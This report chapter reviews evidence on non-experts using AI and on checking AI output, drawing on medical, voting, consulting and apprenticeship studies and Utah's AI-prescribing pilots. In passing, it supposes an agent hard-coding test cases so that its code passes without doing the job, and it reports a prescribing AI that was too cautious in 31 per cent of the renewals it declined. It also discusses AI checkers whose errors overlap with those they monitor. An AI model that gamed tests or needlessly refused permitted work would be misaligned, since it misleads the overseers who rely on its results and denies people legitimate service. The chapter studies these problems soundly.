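People often use AI for work they have never learned to do. If AI helped only people who could check its output, none of them would gain from it. Some are workers taking on tasks beyond their training, such as a consultant writing code for the first time. Others are members of the public who ask a chatbot about chest pain or the voter registration deadline. The workers usually know something about a related field, and a colleague may check the result before it is used. Members of the public often have no related knowledge and nobody to check the answer before they act on it.

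### Consultants doing data science

BCG, whose consultants did worse with GPT-4 on the brand case, also tested whether its generalist consultants could do a data scientist's work. *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, describes three 90-minute tasks in coding, statistics and prediction. BCG would normally have given such work to a data scientist, and most of the consultants said they had no coding experience.

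Each consultant did two of the tasks. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and got 20 minutes of training in using it for technical problems. The control group got 20 minutes of training in using public resources such as Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. BCG's data scientists and researchers at OpenAI had designed the tasks so that GPT-4 could help with the steps and explain them but couldn't solve the whole problem alone.

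Consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than the control group on coding, 20 points higher on statistics and 17 points higher on prediction. As a group, they still did worse than data scientists who worked without AI. Those who could already code a little matched the data scientists on coding and statistics but remained far behind on prediction. Similarly, Anthropic found that most of the difference in success with its coding agent was between novices and intermediate users.

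Wiles and colleagues report the size of the effect more clearly than the size of the sample. They describe a trial of 986 consultants, but their summary gives the sample as 573, and they analyse the work of only the 487 who submitted any. If having ChatGPT affected who submitted work, the groups may have differed in ability as well as in whether they had ChatGPT.

Afterwards everyone answered technical questions on similar topics without ChatGPT. Wiles and colleagues found no evidence that the consultants who had used it did better than the control group. They compare the AI to an exoskeleton, which adds to the wearer's strength only while it is on. The control group had spent the same hours working on the same problems with other help, so the ChatGPT users may still have learned something, but apparently no more than the control group did.

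The consultants who had used ChatGPT were also worse than the control group at guessing which problems it could solve, and tended to overestimate it. They had gained a lot from the tool, but had not learned where it fails from a few hours of successful use. This overestimate would matter when they next had to decide whether to do a technical job themselves or call in a data scientist.

### Apprentices beyond their curriculum

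Germany trains IT workers to a national curriculum, so researchers can tell exactly which tasks lie outside an apprentice's training. Brosch, Langer and colleagues used this in *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, a field experiment with 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve vocational schools. They gave a random subset of the apprentices ChatGPT Pro accounts, while the rest worked without the internet, as they would in their exams. Each apprentice did one task from the curriculum and two from the work of a junior software or network engineer.

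AI raised apprentices' scores by 26 to 31 percentage points on the tasks beyond their training. The largest gain, 44 points, came on work within the curriculum. Across all the tasks, AI roughly doubled their performance. The gain would probably be smaller in an ordinary workplace, where people without AI can at least search the web.

After each task, the apprentices answered four questions about the material without using AI. Those who had used AI for the task understood the material at least as well as those who hadn't, and on several tasks they understood it better. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment understood an unfamiliar library less well after using AI. The results may differ because of how people used AI or what they would have done without it. Apprentices learn little from a hard problem if they give up on it, and AI made them more likely to attempt one. Brosch and colleagues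 asked their questions straight after the tasks, so their results don't show how much the apprentices remembered later.

Apprentices who rated their own AI literacy above the median generally gained more. This difference came mainly from their answers about using AI effectively, and much less from their answers about how the technology works. Schooling before the apprenticeship made no consistent difference. As in Anand and Idan's study, skill with AI predicted gains better than education did, and there are the same doubts about what the skill measure captures.

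### What a mark can hide

The two experiments count against a strong form of the hypothesis, that people cannot gain from AI on work they could neither do nor judge alone. That form was already unlikely, because in the worked model even someone who never checks the AI's output gains whenever the AI is right more often than they are.

The results are still consistent with a weaker form of the hypothesis, since the consultants who could already code came closest to the data scientists' performance and the apprentices gained most on work they had trained for. Both groups could also check some of the AI's work. A consultant can test a program by running it, and a final-year IT apprentice can follow much of a network engineer's reasoning.

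Both experiments also measured success in marks, which can hide the harm done by errors that nobody notices. In a test, a wrong answer and a blank page both earn nothing. At work, a supervisor who sees a blank page knows to give the job to someone else, while a wrong answer may go into use. Brosch and colleagues found that AI raised the share of apprentices who submitted a substantive answer, and raised it most on the tasks where those without AI did worst. Among apprentices who submitted something, those with AI also scored higher, so the extra answers weren't just padding, though some were surely wrong.

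In an invented example, 100 apprentices try a hard task. Without AI, 30 get it right, 20 get it wrong and 50 leave it blank. With AI, 60 get it right, 35 get it wrong and five leave it blank. On a test, their score doubles. An employer gets 30 more right answers but also 15 more wrong ones, and loses overall if a wrong answer that slips through costs more than twice what a right one is worth. In much everyday IT work, a wrong answer would cost less than that, because someone would quickly notice and fix the fault, but a hole in a firewall could cost far more.

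Partial marks raise a similar problem. A network design that earns 70 marks out of 100 may be a good start for an engineer to finish, but useless or dangerous if left as it is. As with the early writing and law-exam studies, higher marks don't show that people could safely do the work without an expert to check it.

### Laypeople with medical questions

Patients often ask a chatbot because they have no expert to consult, so no expert checks the answer. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted self-diagnosis, points out that laypeople are not trained to interpret symptoms, weigh possible illnesses against each other or judge whether an answer fits their own case. They have few independent ways to check advice, so they depend more on what the system suggests.

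An Oxford-led trial by Bean and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, suggests that an accurate model is not enough for its users to reach the right answer. The researchers gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what care to seek. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the language models in this trial identified the correct condition in 94.9 per cent of scenarios when used alone, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases.

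People with a model also did no better than the control group at choosing the right level of care, and did worse at identifying relevant conditions, according to *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (first posted in 2024 and since updated). The paper says Bean and colleagues attributed the failure to incomplete exchanges of information and to people's difficulty in using the models' suggestions.

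Someone who gave a model the full scenario and accepted its answer unchecked would have been right about 19 times in 20, so too much trust in a faulty AI can't be the main explanation. Much of the loss must have come from users leaving out information the model needed or failing to act on a good suggestion. Some users may also have accepted wrong answers, but the models would probably have given fewer of those with the full scenario.

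The worked model leaves this out, because every user in it gets drafts of the same quality. In a medical conversation, the quality of the answer depends on what the patient says, and a patient who doesn't know medicine doesn't know which facts matter. The patient may then not understand the answer, not believe it, or pick the wrong illness from a list. Only the last two are failures of checking in this report's sense. The trial is good evidence that laypeople can fail to benefit from a capable AI, but poor communication explains the result at least as well as a failure to spot errors.

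Medical training doesn't guarantee a benefit either. Goh and colleagues ran a trial with 50 physicians and found that access to a language model did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although the model did well on its own. The physicians could presumably describe a case properly and judge the reply. They may have trusted their first diagnosis too much, or the trial may have been too small to detect a modest gain.

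Bean and colleagues used imagined cases. Real patients know their own symptoms better than someone reading a description does, and have more reason to keep asking. But they may also be frightened, in pain or too tired to read a long reply.

### Advice before questions

Hua and colleagues illustrate the problem with a patient who types "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". ChatGPT's reply, in July 2026, began with the common causes of vomiting, suggested sips of water and bland food, listed some warning signs and only then asked about other medical conditions. Suppose the patient reads to the end and mentions a "sugar problem", a skipped insulin injection and strange breathing. These suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood that needs urgent treatment. A patient who stopped reading after the advice about bland food would have gone to bed without mentioning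 these details.

Every sentence in the first half of that reply could be correct for most people who vomit, so even a careful reader who looked up each claim would find nothing wrong. The danger is that nobody has asked about diabetes yet, and the patient would notice this only if they knew that diabetes changes what the symptoms mean.

Hua and colleagues wrote four such cases to test how often models give advice before asking questions, and ran each case once on three models that approximated ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In nine of the 12 conversations, the first reply included home-care advice. In the vomiting case, none of the three models initially asked about long-term illness or regular medicines. When a patient later announced a plainly unsafe plan, such as sleeping off the symptoms, the models corrected it eight times out of nine, so a patient who keeps talking is much safer than one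 who leaves after the first reply.

A short instruction to ask questions first stopped the models from giving early advice in all 12 conversations, although only one of the three then asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines at the start. The models also did better when the first message sounded alarming. All three opened the chest-pain case with emergency warnings and questions. Four invented cases can show that 2026 models sometimes give advice too early, but not how common this is.

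### Would newer models do better?

Testing models alone cannot answer this question, since the models in the Oxford trial already did very well on diagnosis by themselves. Most later studies still test models without users. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) gave 22 ChatGPT models 45 cases, ten times each, and asked whether the patient needed emergency care, other medical care or self-care. The best model was right 74 per cent of the time, and newer models were no better overall. The newest models they name date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the models people use now.

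*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues of ChatGPT Health, a version of the chatbot made for health questions. The tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6 per cent of clear emergencies and too urgent in 64.8 per cent of cases that patients could have treated at home. Hua and colleagues report that in borderline cases its advice also shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when the description included friends or relatives playing down the symptoms. A layperson could therefore skew the advice by repeating a spouse's reassurance.

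*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) disputes how much of this failure is due to the models. It argues that the way researchers pose the cases, particularly as structured exam questions, affects the measured results. That study also had no human participants, so neither result shows what people do with the advice.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with two versions of an agent that takes people step by step through preparing for a doctor's appointment. The trial was offered to 5,960 American adults on the Google Health app. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to each patient than the chatbot's, and about equally safe. Users of the agents more often said they felt prepared and knew what to ask. The trial suggests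 that a better-designed conversation can draw out more of the important information, but people who feel better prepared may not make better decisions.

Laypeople's opinions may be a poor guide to the quality of medical answers. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions written in the style of patients. The physicians' ratings differed clearly among the three, while the laypeople liked them all about equally. Among ChatGPT's answers, those that physicians found more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. With so few raters, this is only weak evidence, but it fits the worry that people without expertise judge an answer by how it reads.

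Advice can also be biased without containing an error. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a field experiment at a public hospital in Sichuan, where researchers offered a chatbot to randomly chosen patients when they booked an appointment. The chatbot's safety rules make it cautious about medicines, so patients may arrive at the hospital favouring tests over drugs. A doctor might find nothing wrong with any single piece of advice, and a patient who sees only one conversation cannot detect the overall bias.

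### Wrong answers about voting

Anyone can check an AI's answer about voting rules on an official website, so this seems a much easier case than medicine. But general knowledge is little help in judging the answer. States United's *AI and Elections* explains that registration deadlines, postal-ballot procedures and polling places differ between American states, counties and precincts, and change with each election. A voter who remembers the rules from last time, or from another state, may find a wrong answer plausible.

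Before the midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two features of Google Search. The testers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions to match what people ask. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9 per cent of October's answers on voting logistics contained a wrong or outdated fact. In 5.9 per cent of answers, the mistake could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

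Claude's voting answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. A voter who can't check an answer could still get far fewer wrong ones by choosing a more accurate service, but few voters are likely to have known these rates. The testers also asked some of the questions in Spanish, and 32 per cent of those got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 per cent of the same questions in English.

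McQue (2026) reported the results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, and some of the companies responded. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises their replies. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the testers did part of their work through an interface for software developers. The nonprofit replied that it had compared answers from that interface with those from the website and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's responses to election questions.

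OpenAI objected that the experiment was designed to produce a particular response and did not reflect how most voters use ChatGPT. That objection applies better to a separate NPR test, in which reporters pressed chatbots to suggest candidates, than to questions taken from ordinary searches. In any case, the problem may affect few conversations. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 0.51 per cent of American conversations in Claude's consumer app are about elections or voting, although Anthropic expected the share to rise towards election day.

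Almost every voter can check an answer about a deadline, but they have to find the official page to do it, as they would have without AI. A chatbot therefore saves time for voters who accept its answer without checking, but almost none for those who check, though it can still help them by linking to the right page.

In one test example, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. A customer support agent who sends a bad suggestion can try another within minutes, but a voter who relies on one of those dates discovers the mistake too late to register. The test involved no voters, so it did not measure how many people would act on a wrong answer or whether they would make fewer mistakes with an ordinary search.

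### Right on average or right every time

A user who can't check an AI's output has to rely on its track record, usually measured by average accuracy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an average can leave out. The exam has 544 questions that are easy for most people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in sets of four that test the same skill with small changes, for instance to names or layout.

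The five best of 18 current models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would answer all four versions in a set correctly four times in a row. By this measure the same five models averaged 85.8 per cent. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, fell from 97.8 per cent to 92.4, and Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2 to 63.0, so the gap between them grew from less than seven points to almost 30.

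Average accuracy is the right measure of how far to trust a single answer, but consistency matters when someone relies on AI for a long series of answers or for a job in which every step must be right. Suppose an AI gets each step right 97 per cent of the time and its errors fall at random. The novice in the worked model, who never checks, gets 97 per cent of steps right. The expert, who catches 95 per cent of errors and repairs nine in ten of those, gets 99.6 per cent right. The gap is less than three percentage points on one step, but over 16 steps the novice has a 61 per cent chance of getting everything right and the expert has a 93 per cent chance. People who can check AI output can therefore keep a large advantage even when the AI is very good, if the work is long and one mistake spoils it.

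Errors don't fall at random. If they did, GPT-6.2 Astra would have got only about 70 per cent of the sets entirely right. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, and half from questions it got wrong on only some tries. A user who asks again will sometimes see the answer change, and will know to be careful. But if the model repeats its mistake, asking again may only make the user more confident.

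Success with similar questions is a weak guide too. Most sets that a leading model failed contained only one question it ever got wrong. In one set about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version but rarely failed the other three. The jagged frontier therefore appears even among very similar questions. A person who has seen a model succeed on three examples of a task may reasonably trust it with a fourth that it gets wrong.

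Wrong answers also usually come without a warning. When they answered wrongly, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative 39 per cent of the time, Google's 14 per cent and OpenAI's 7 per cent. Kelly and colleagues did not count how often the models hedged when they were right, so hedging may be a poor sign that an answer is wrong. In about 40 per cent of cases the answer was a near miss, such as a count that was off by one, which is harder to notice than an absurd answer.

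These figures are too pessimistic as estimates of everyday reliability, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that some model had already failed. Misread images accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, so people who use AI only for text should see fewer mistakes of this kind. People working without tools were themselves right only 90.8 per cent of the time on the original question in each set, and nobody tested whether they would be right 16 times running. Most users could check the exam's questions by looking, so the results do not show how consistent the same models are on a drug dose or a point of tax law, where a user without training would not see the mistake.

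## Can someone or something other than the user do the checking?

A user who can't spot an AI's mistakes can still use it safely if someone or something else catches them in time. An expert can check the output before anyone uses it, or a tool can make it easier for users to check for themselves. Software can run some checks automatically. Professionals can review every output at first and fewer once the AI has a track record. These arrangements differ in who pays for the checking and in which errors get through.

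| Arrangement | Who pays | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert check before release | The organisation that publishes the material | Errors in what everyone receives | Errors in answers to a user's own questions |
| Help for the user's own check | The user, in time | Claims that a source contradicts | Errors the user has no reason to look up |
| Automatic check | Whoever writes the rules or tests | Anything that breaks a written rule | Anything the rules leave out |
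| Staged professional review | The provider | Common errors, early on | Rare errors, once reviewers see only a sample |

### Checking before release

The judgement burden, as Dang and Nguyen call it, depends on how much the AI's output varies in quality and on who has to check it. If a university tells 300 students to ask a chatbot about inflation, each has to decide whether to trust the explanation. If a tutor checks one explanation and gives it to everyone, the students have much less to judge, so Dang and Nguyen expect weaker students to benefit most.

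Their study covers 170 first-year economics students at a British university, 85 in each of two years. In the second year, the lecturer used Google's NotebookLM, which works from documents the user uploads, to turn the macroeconomics slides and readings into podcasts, lists of common questions and study guides with quizzes. A teaching assistant the students knew checked everything against the course documents and regenerated sections that were vague or didn't fit. The microeconomics half was the comparison.

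About three-quarters of the 2.34-mark average advantage in macroeconomics came from the lowest-scoring fifth. The share of marks below 60 per cent, the boundary for the degree class most graduate employers look for, was 24.7 percentage points lower than expected from the comparison. The share below the first-class boundary barely changed.

Part of this result comes from a decline in the other half of the course. The number of students below the 60 per cent boundary fell from 20 to 9 in macroeconomics and rose from 6 to 16 in microeconomics. The method assumes that macroeconomics results would otherwise have worsened as much as microeconomics results did, so nearly half of the 24.7 points comes from the microeconomics marks. Without the eight lowest scorers in macroeconomics from the earlier year, the average advantage drops to 1.41 marks, which could be due to chance. The estimate at the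 60 per cent boundary is still about 20 points without them.

The design can't show whether the checking helped, because the students who got checked materials also got more materials. A podcast that students can pause and replay may help those who struggle to follow lectures in a second language, and quizzes help people remember what they have read. Unchecked versions might have helped as much if the AI's drafts were mostly right, and Dang and Nguyen don't report how many errors the assistant removed. They propose randomly assigning students to checked or unchecked versions of the same materials. If the judgement burden matters, the unchecked versions should help weaker students less than the checked ones, or not at all.

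They also cite the school maths experiment by Bastani and colleagues, in which a guarded tutor that withheld answers largely avoided the harm that unrestricted AI did to students' learning. But that harm didn't depend on the AI making mistakes, because a student who copies a correct answer learns as little as one who copies a wrong answer. The guarded tutor protected students by keeping them working, whereas the teaching assistant spared them some of the work of checking, so a school might need both.

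Checking before release takes little time per person when many people use the same material. The assistant and lecturer spent about half an hour a week on it, or 2.5 hours in all, which is less than two minutes per student. For a class of 300, the same 2.5 hours would come to half a minute per student. If each of the 300 instead asked a chatbot one question and a tutor spent two minutes checking each answer, the checking would take ten hours, and students would have to wait for their answers.

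The materials carried the label "AI-generated and academically verified", and some students said they relaxed when they saw it. One had been listening for mistakes until then. Others said the label freed them to ask deeper questions. But the label could stay in place while the checking becomes hasty, for instance if the lecturer generates more material than the assistant has time to read. Students would then be less alert to errors than if they had seen no label. Dang and Nguyen suggest keeping a record of who checked what, and when.

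### Helping users check for themselves

When users ask their own questions, nobody can check the answers in advance, but a tool can make it easier for users to check them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested several kinds of help for people hired online to judge whether sentences from Google's Gemini models were accurate. The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict.

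Across 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right 87.7 per cent of the time and individual people were right 75.1 per cent of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, a majority vote of people was right 71.3 per cent of the time and the fact-checker 60.5 per cent. Jain and colleagues used these hard sentences to compare kinds of help by showing each group of people different parts of the fact-checker's output.

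People without help were individually right 69.3 per cent of the time in this round, compared with 73.3 per cent for those who saw the search results and quotations but not the AI's reasoning or verdict. No other kind of help produced a clear improvement. People who also saw the reasoning and verdict were right 86 per cent of the time when the verdict was right, but did worse than unaided people when it was wrong. People who saw the quotations alone did better than unaided people when the hidden verdict was right (79.3 per cent against 71.3) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0 against 61.5).

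If an AI finds a useful quotation but draws the wrong conclusion from it, a reader who sees only the quotation may still draw the right one. The BCG consultants who accepted GPT-4's wrong recommendation found its reasons convincing, so they might have done better with a tool that only pointed them to the relevant interview passages, though nobody has tested this.

The benefit disappeared as people improved. By a later round, raters from the same pool had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. The quotations no longer helped them with the hard sentences, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than when they worked alone. A tool that helps beginners may therefore hold back the same people a few months later, and a company would miss this if it tested the tool only once.

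This kind of checking is also slow. The raters judged about 13 to 25 sentences an hour, depending on the round. At that pace, checking a 20-sentence answer would take about 50 to 90 minutes. The raters were paid to do this, and someone who just wants an answer may not open the quotations.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result on harder tasks, such as recognising a deceptive AI or an unsafe plan. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items and took the most common answer from each group of three. Some groups saw three possible answers from an AI, in random order, each with a reason. Others worked through the task in parts, most of which the AI had usually already filled in.

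Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5 per cent without help to 61.7 per cent with the list of answers and 64.5 per cent with the divided task. But on questions the AI got wrong, accuracy fell from about 36 per cent to between 21 and 22 per cent. On questions the AI got right, it rose by 7 points with one kind of help and 12 with the other. Help made people agree with the AI more often, so they corrected fewer of its mistakes. When the AI ranked a wrong answer first but the list also included the right one, people seldom picked the right one, even though they couldn't see the ranking.

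Shi and colleagues did not assign the kinds of help at random, so something else may explain part of the difference. Still, a company that measured only overall accuracy would have missed that difference. If people are meant to correct the AI, their accuracy on the questions it gets wrong is a more useful measure.

### Proofs and tests

Mathematics has the strongest automatic check. A mathematician or an AI can write a proof in Lean, a computer language for spelling out every step of a proof. A program then confirms that each step follows from earlier steps and the basic rules of mathematics. Someone who knows nothing about the subject can run the program and learn that the proof is correct.

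But Lean does not check whether the formal statement is the one people care about. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone carelessly defined "prime" to include every odd number, the statement would be trivial to prove, since 10 is 1 plus 9, 12 is 1 plus 11, and so on. Lean would accept the proof, and the real conjecture would still be open. So a mathematician has to read the statement and its definitions, but these are usually far shorter than the proof.

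Most work has no check this complete. A software test tries a program only on particular cases, so an agent can sometimes pass without doing the job. Suppose a shop's tests check that an order of $80 costs $88 with tax and an order of $50 costs $55. An agent could write code that calculates the tax, or code that recognises those two orders and returns the expected totals. Both versions pass, but the second fails on orders of any other amount.

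A user who can't read the code can't easily tell these two versions apart. A company can reduce the risk by running further tests that the agent can't see or change. Those tests would have to include an order of, say, $63.

### Can one AI check another?

A second AI could check output in place of a human, cheaply and without getting tired, but Catalini and colleagues warn that this gives false confidence if both systems have the same blind spots. Other researchers have measured a large overlap between the errors of different AI systems.

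Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula to work out how often two models will accept the same false claim:

share both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated. Suppose each model accepts 100 out of 1,000 false claims. If their errors are unrelated, only 10 false claims get past both models, so the second model catches 90 of the first one's 100 mistakes. If the correlation is 0.36, about 42 get past both, so the second model catches only about 58.

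Choosing a checker from a different company may help only a little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families on true and false claims, using detectors that read each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type of detector, that share was slightly higher for mixed pairs than for same-family pairs. The accuracy of the individual models mattered more than whether they came from different families. When the researchers used the models' written answers instead, both models in a pair accepted about 13 per cent of the false claims.

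More accurate models may overlap more in their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong on one public ranking, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. The overlap was greater among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. An AI judge also tended to overrate models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

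Adding more checkers doesn't help much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391 on the main set of questions. A standard formula converts this into the number of fully independent judges that would provide as much information:

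9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones (1 ÷ 0.391). When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have all been wrong together. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable disagreements, since Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and some of the sentences are ambiguous.

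A test with more clear-cut answers had a similar result. On questions about Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a user could not have told which one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) concludes that reliability has to come from better models or from giving models sources to work from, not from a vote.

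People's errors overlap less with a model's than another model's errors do. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of a Claude model and a Gemini model, and 0.41 between people and models. In the example with 1,000 false claims, a checker would catch 36 per cent of the first model's mistakes if their errors had a correlation of 0.60, and 53 per cent if the correlation were 0.41. People who are no more accurate than a second model can therefore be better at checking the first, as long as they judge the work before they see the first model's answer.

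Despite these results, an imperfect AI check can be worthwhile if it costs almost nothing. In the worked model, a novice who never checks an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time has a success rate of 0.90. An AI reviewer that caught 58 per cent of the errors would raise that rate only to 0.92, because the novice would often fail when redoing the task. Sending the rejected drafts to the expert instead would raise it to 0.95. Both improvements assume that the reviewer never rejects good work.

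A user without expertise can also catch some errors by asking a question in opposite ways. If an AI agrees both that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, the user can tell that one answer is wrong without knowing which. Gorbett and colleagues found that this method could catch between 30 and 78 per cent of the errors that two models shared in their written answers, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes. The models made the remaining errors consistently, so this kind of rephrasing would not expose them.

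### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their face with a phone. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the AI can choose only from pre-approved treatments that are applied to the skin, and it can't treat severe acne.

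For the first 100 patients, physicians approve every prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 400, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews each case afterwards. After that, physicians review only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology describes one physician in the first stage and weekly samples in the last, whereas ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which draws on the company's post, describes two physicians and a 10 per cent sample each month, plus every case with a side effect. The AI moves to the next stage only if it agrees with physicians at least 95 per cent of the time, it causes no serious harm, and the state approves in writing.

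Reviewing 100 patients is enough to find common errors but not rare ones. If one prescription in 200 is dangerous, the chance that a review includes no such case is 61 per cent for the first 100 patients and 8 per cent for the first 500. If physicians found no dangerous prescriptions among 500 patients, they could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below about 0.6 per cent. That limit would be low enough for a cream that mostly causes dry skin, but too high for a drug that can kill.

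The reviewers could also miss errors that start with the questionnaire. A physician who sees only the answers and the scan may agree with the AI because both lack a detail the questionnaire didn't cover. This would repeat the problem with the vomiting patient, whom the chatbots didn't initially ask about diabetes. Patients can also raise such details by messaging a physician through the app, but they may not know which ones matter.

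An older pilot in Utah, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, shows that agreement can be hard to interpret. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, company physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the renewals the AI recommended. After a second physician reviewed the disputed cases, 97 per cent of all the renewals had been approved by at least one physician. The AI would miss the acne pilot's 95 per cent target on the first figure and meet it on the second. The physicians also thought the AI was too cautious in 31 per cent of the cases where it declined to renew, so its errors included unnecessary delays.

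The provider pays for this checking, and may save little until it ends. Seven months into the renewal pilot, doctors were still reviewing the AI's decisions in the first stage. A company therefore has reason to want its AI to pass quickly, and in both pilots physicians who work with the company do at least some of the reviewing. Utah has begun an independent review of the renewal pilot. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board had called for the pilot's immediate suspension, and said it had heard about the pilot only after it was running.

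The state also gives Nolla a financial reason to be careful. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm that the AI's output causes. That incentive is weaker if patients never learn that the prescription caused the harm.

### Before offering AI to non-experts

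An organisation that wants to give AI to people who can't judge its work needs to know how often it will be wrong, how much harm a mistake can do, whether anyone can undo the harm, and who can detect a mistake in time. A simple formula shows how these fit together:

net benefit per use = (1 − e) × B − e × [d × F + (1 − d) × H] − C

The error rate is e, and someone catches a share d of the errors in time. A right answer has benefit B compared with having no AI, and a missed error does harm H. The burden is F for fixing a caught error and C for each check.

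Suppose a right answer is worth $30, a missed error costs $1,000, and the AI is wrong 5 per cent of the time. Without any checking, the organisation's users lose an average of $21.50 per use. If a $5 check catches 90 per cent of the errors, and each caught error costs $10 to fix, they gain an average of about $18 per use. If the same check finds the errors only after they have done their harm, users lose an average of $26.50 per use, which is worse than not checking.

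Without a checker, this AI would be worth offering only if it were wrong less than about 2.9 per cent of the time. The organisation should measure the error rate with its own users, because a model can do far better when tested alone than when people use it, as happened in the Oxford-led medical trial. The rate can also differ between groups, such as people who ask in another language, and can change whenever the developer updates the model.

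Average harm can be misleading too. If 99 out of 100 missed errors cost $10 each and the other costs $99,010, the average is $1,000, but a small trial may never include the expensive one. The organisation needs to consider the worst plausible mistake as well as the mistakes it has already seen.

The person best placed to notice a mistake is often not the user. The table applies this to four uses of AI.

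| Use | Who could notice a mistake | In time? | Can anyone undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to a support customer | The customer | Usually, within minutes | Usually |
| Voter registration deadline | An election official | Only if the voter asks before the deadline | Often not |
| Acne cream | The patient or a reviewing physician | Usually | Usually, by stopping the treatment |
| Prediction of which staff will leave | A data specialist | Only if one checks before managers act | Partly |

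When voters ask about the registration deadline, the organisation could have the AI send them to the official page instead of answering. It could also require a specialist to approve the staff prediction model before it reaches a manager. If nobody can detect a serious mistake in time, the organisation can only limit what the AI may do, as Utah did by keeping pills and severe acne out of the pilot.
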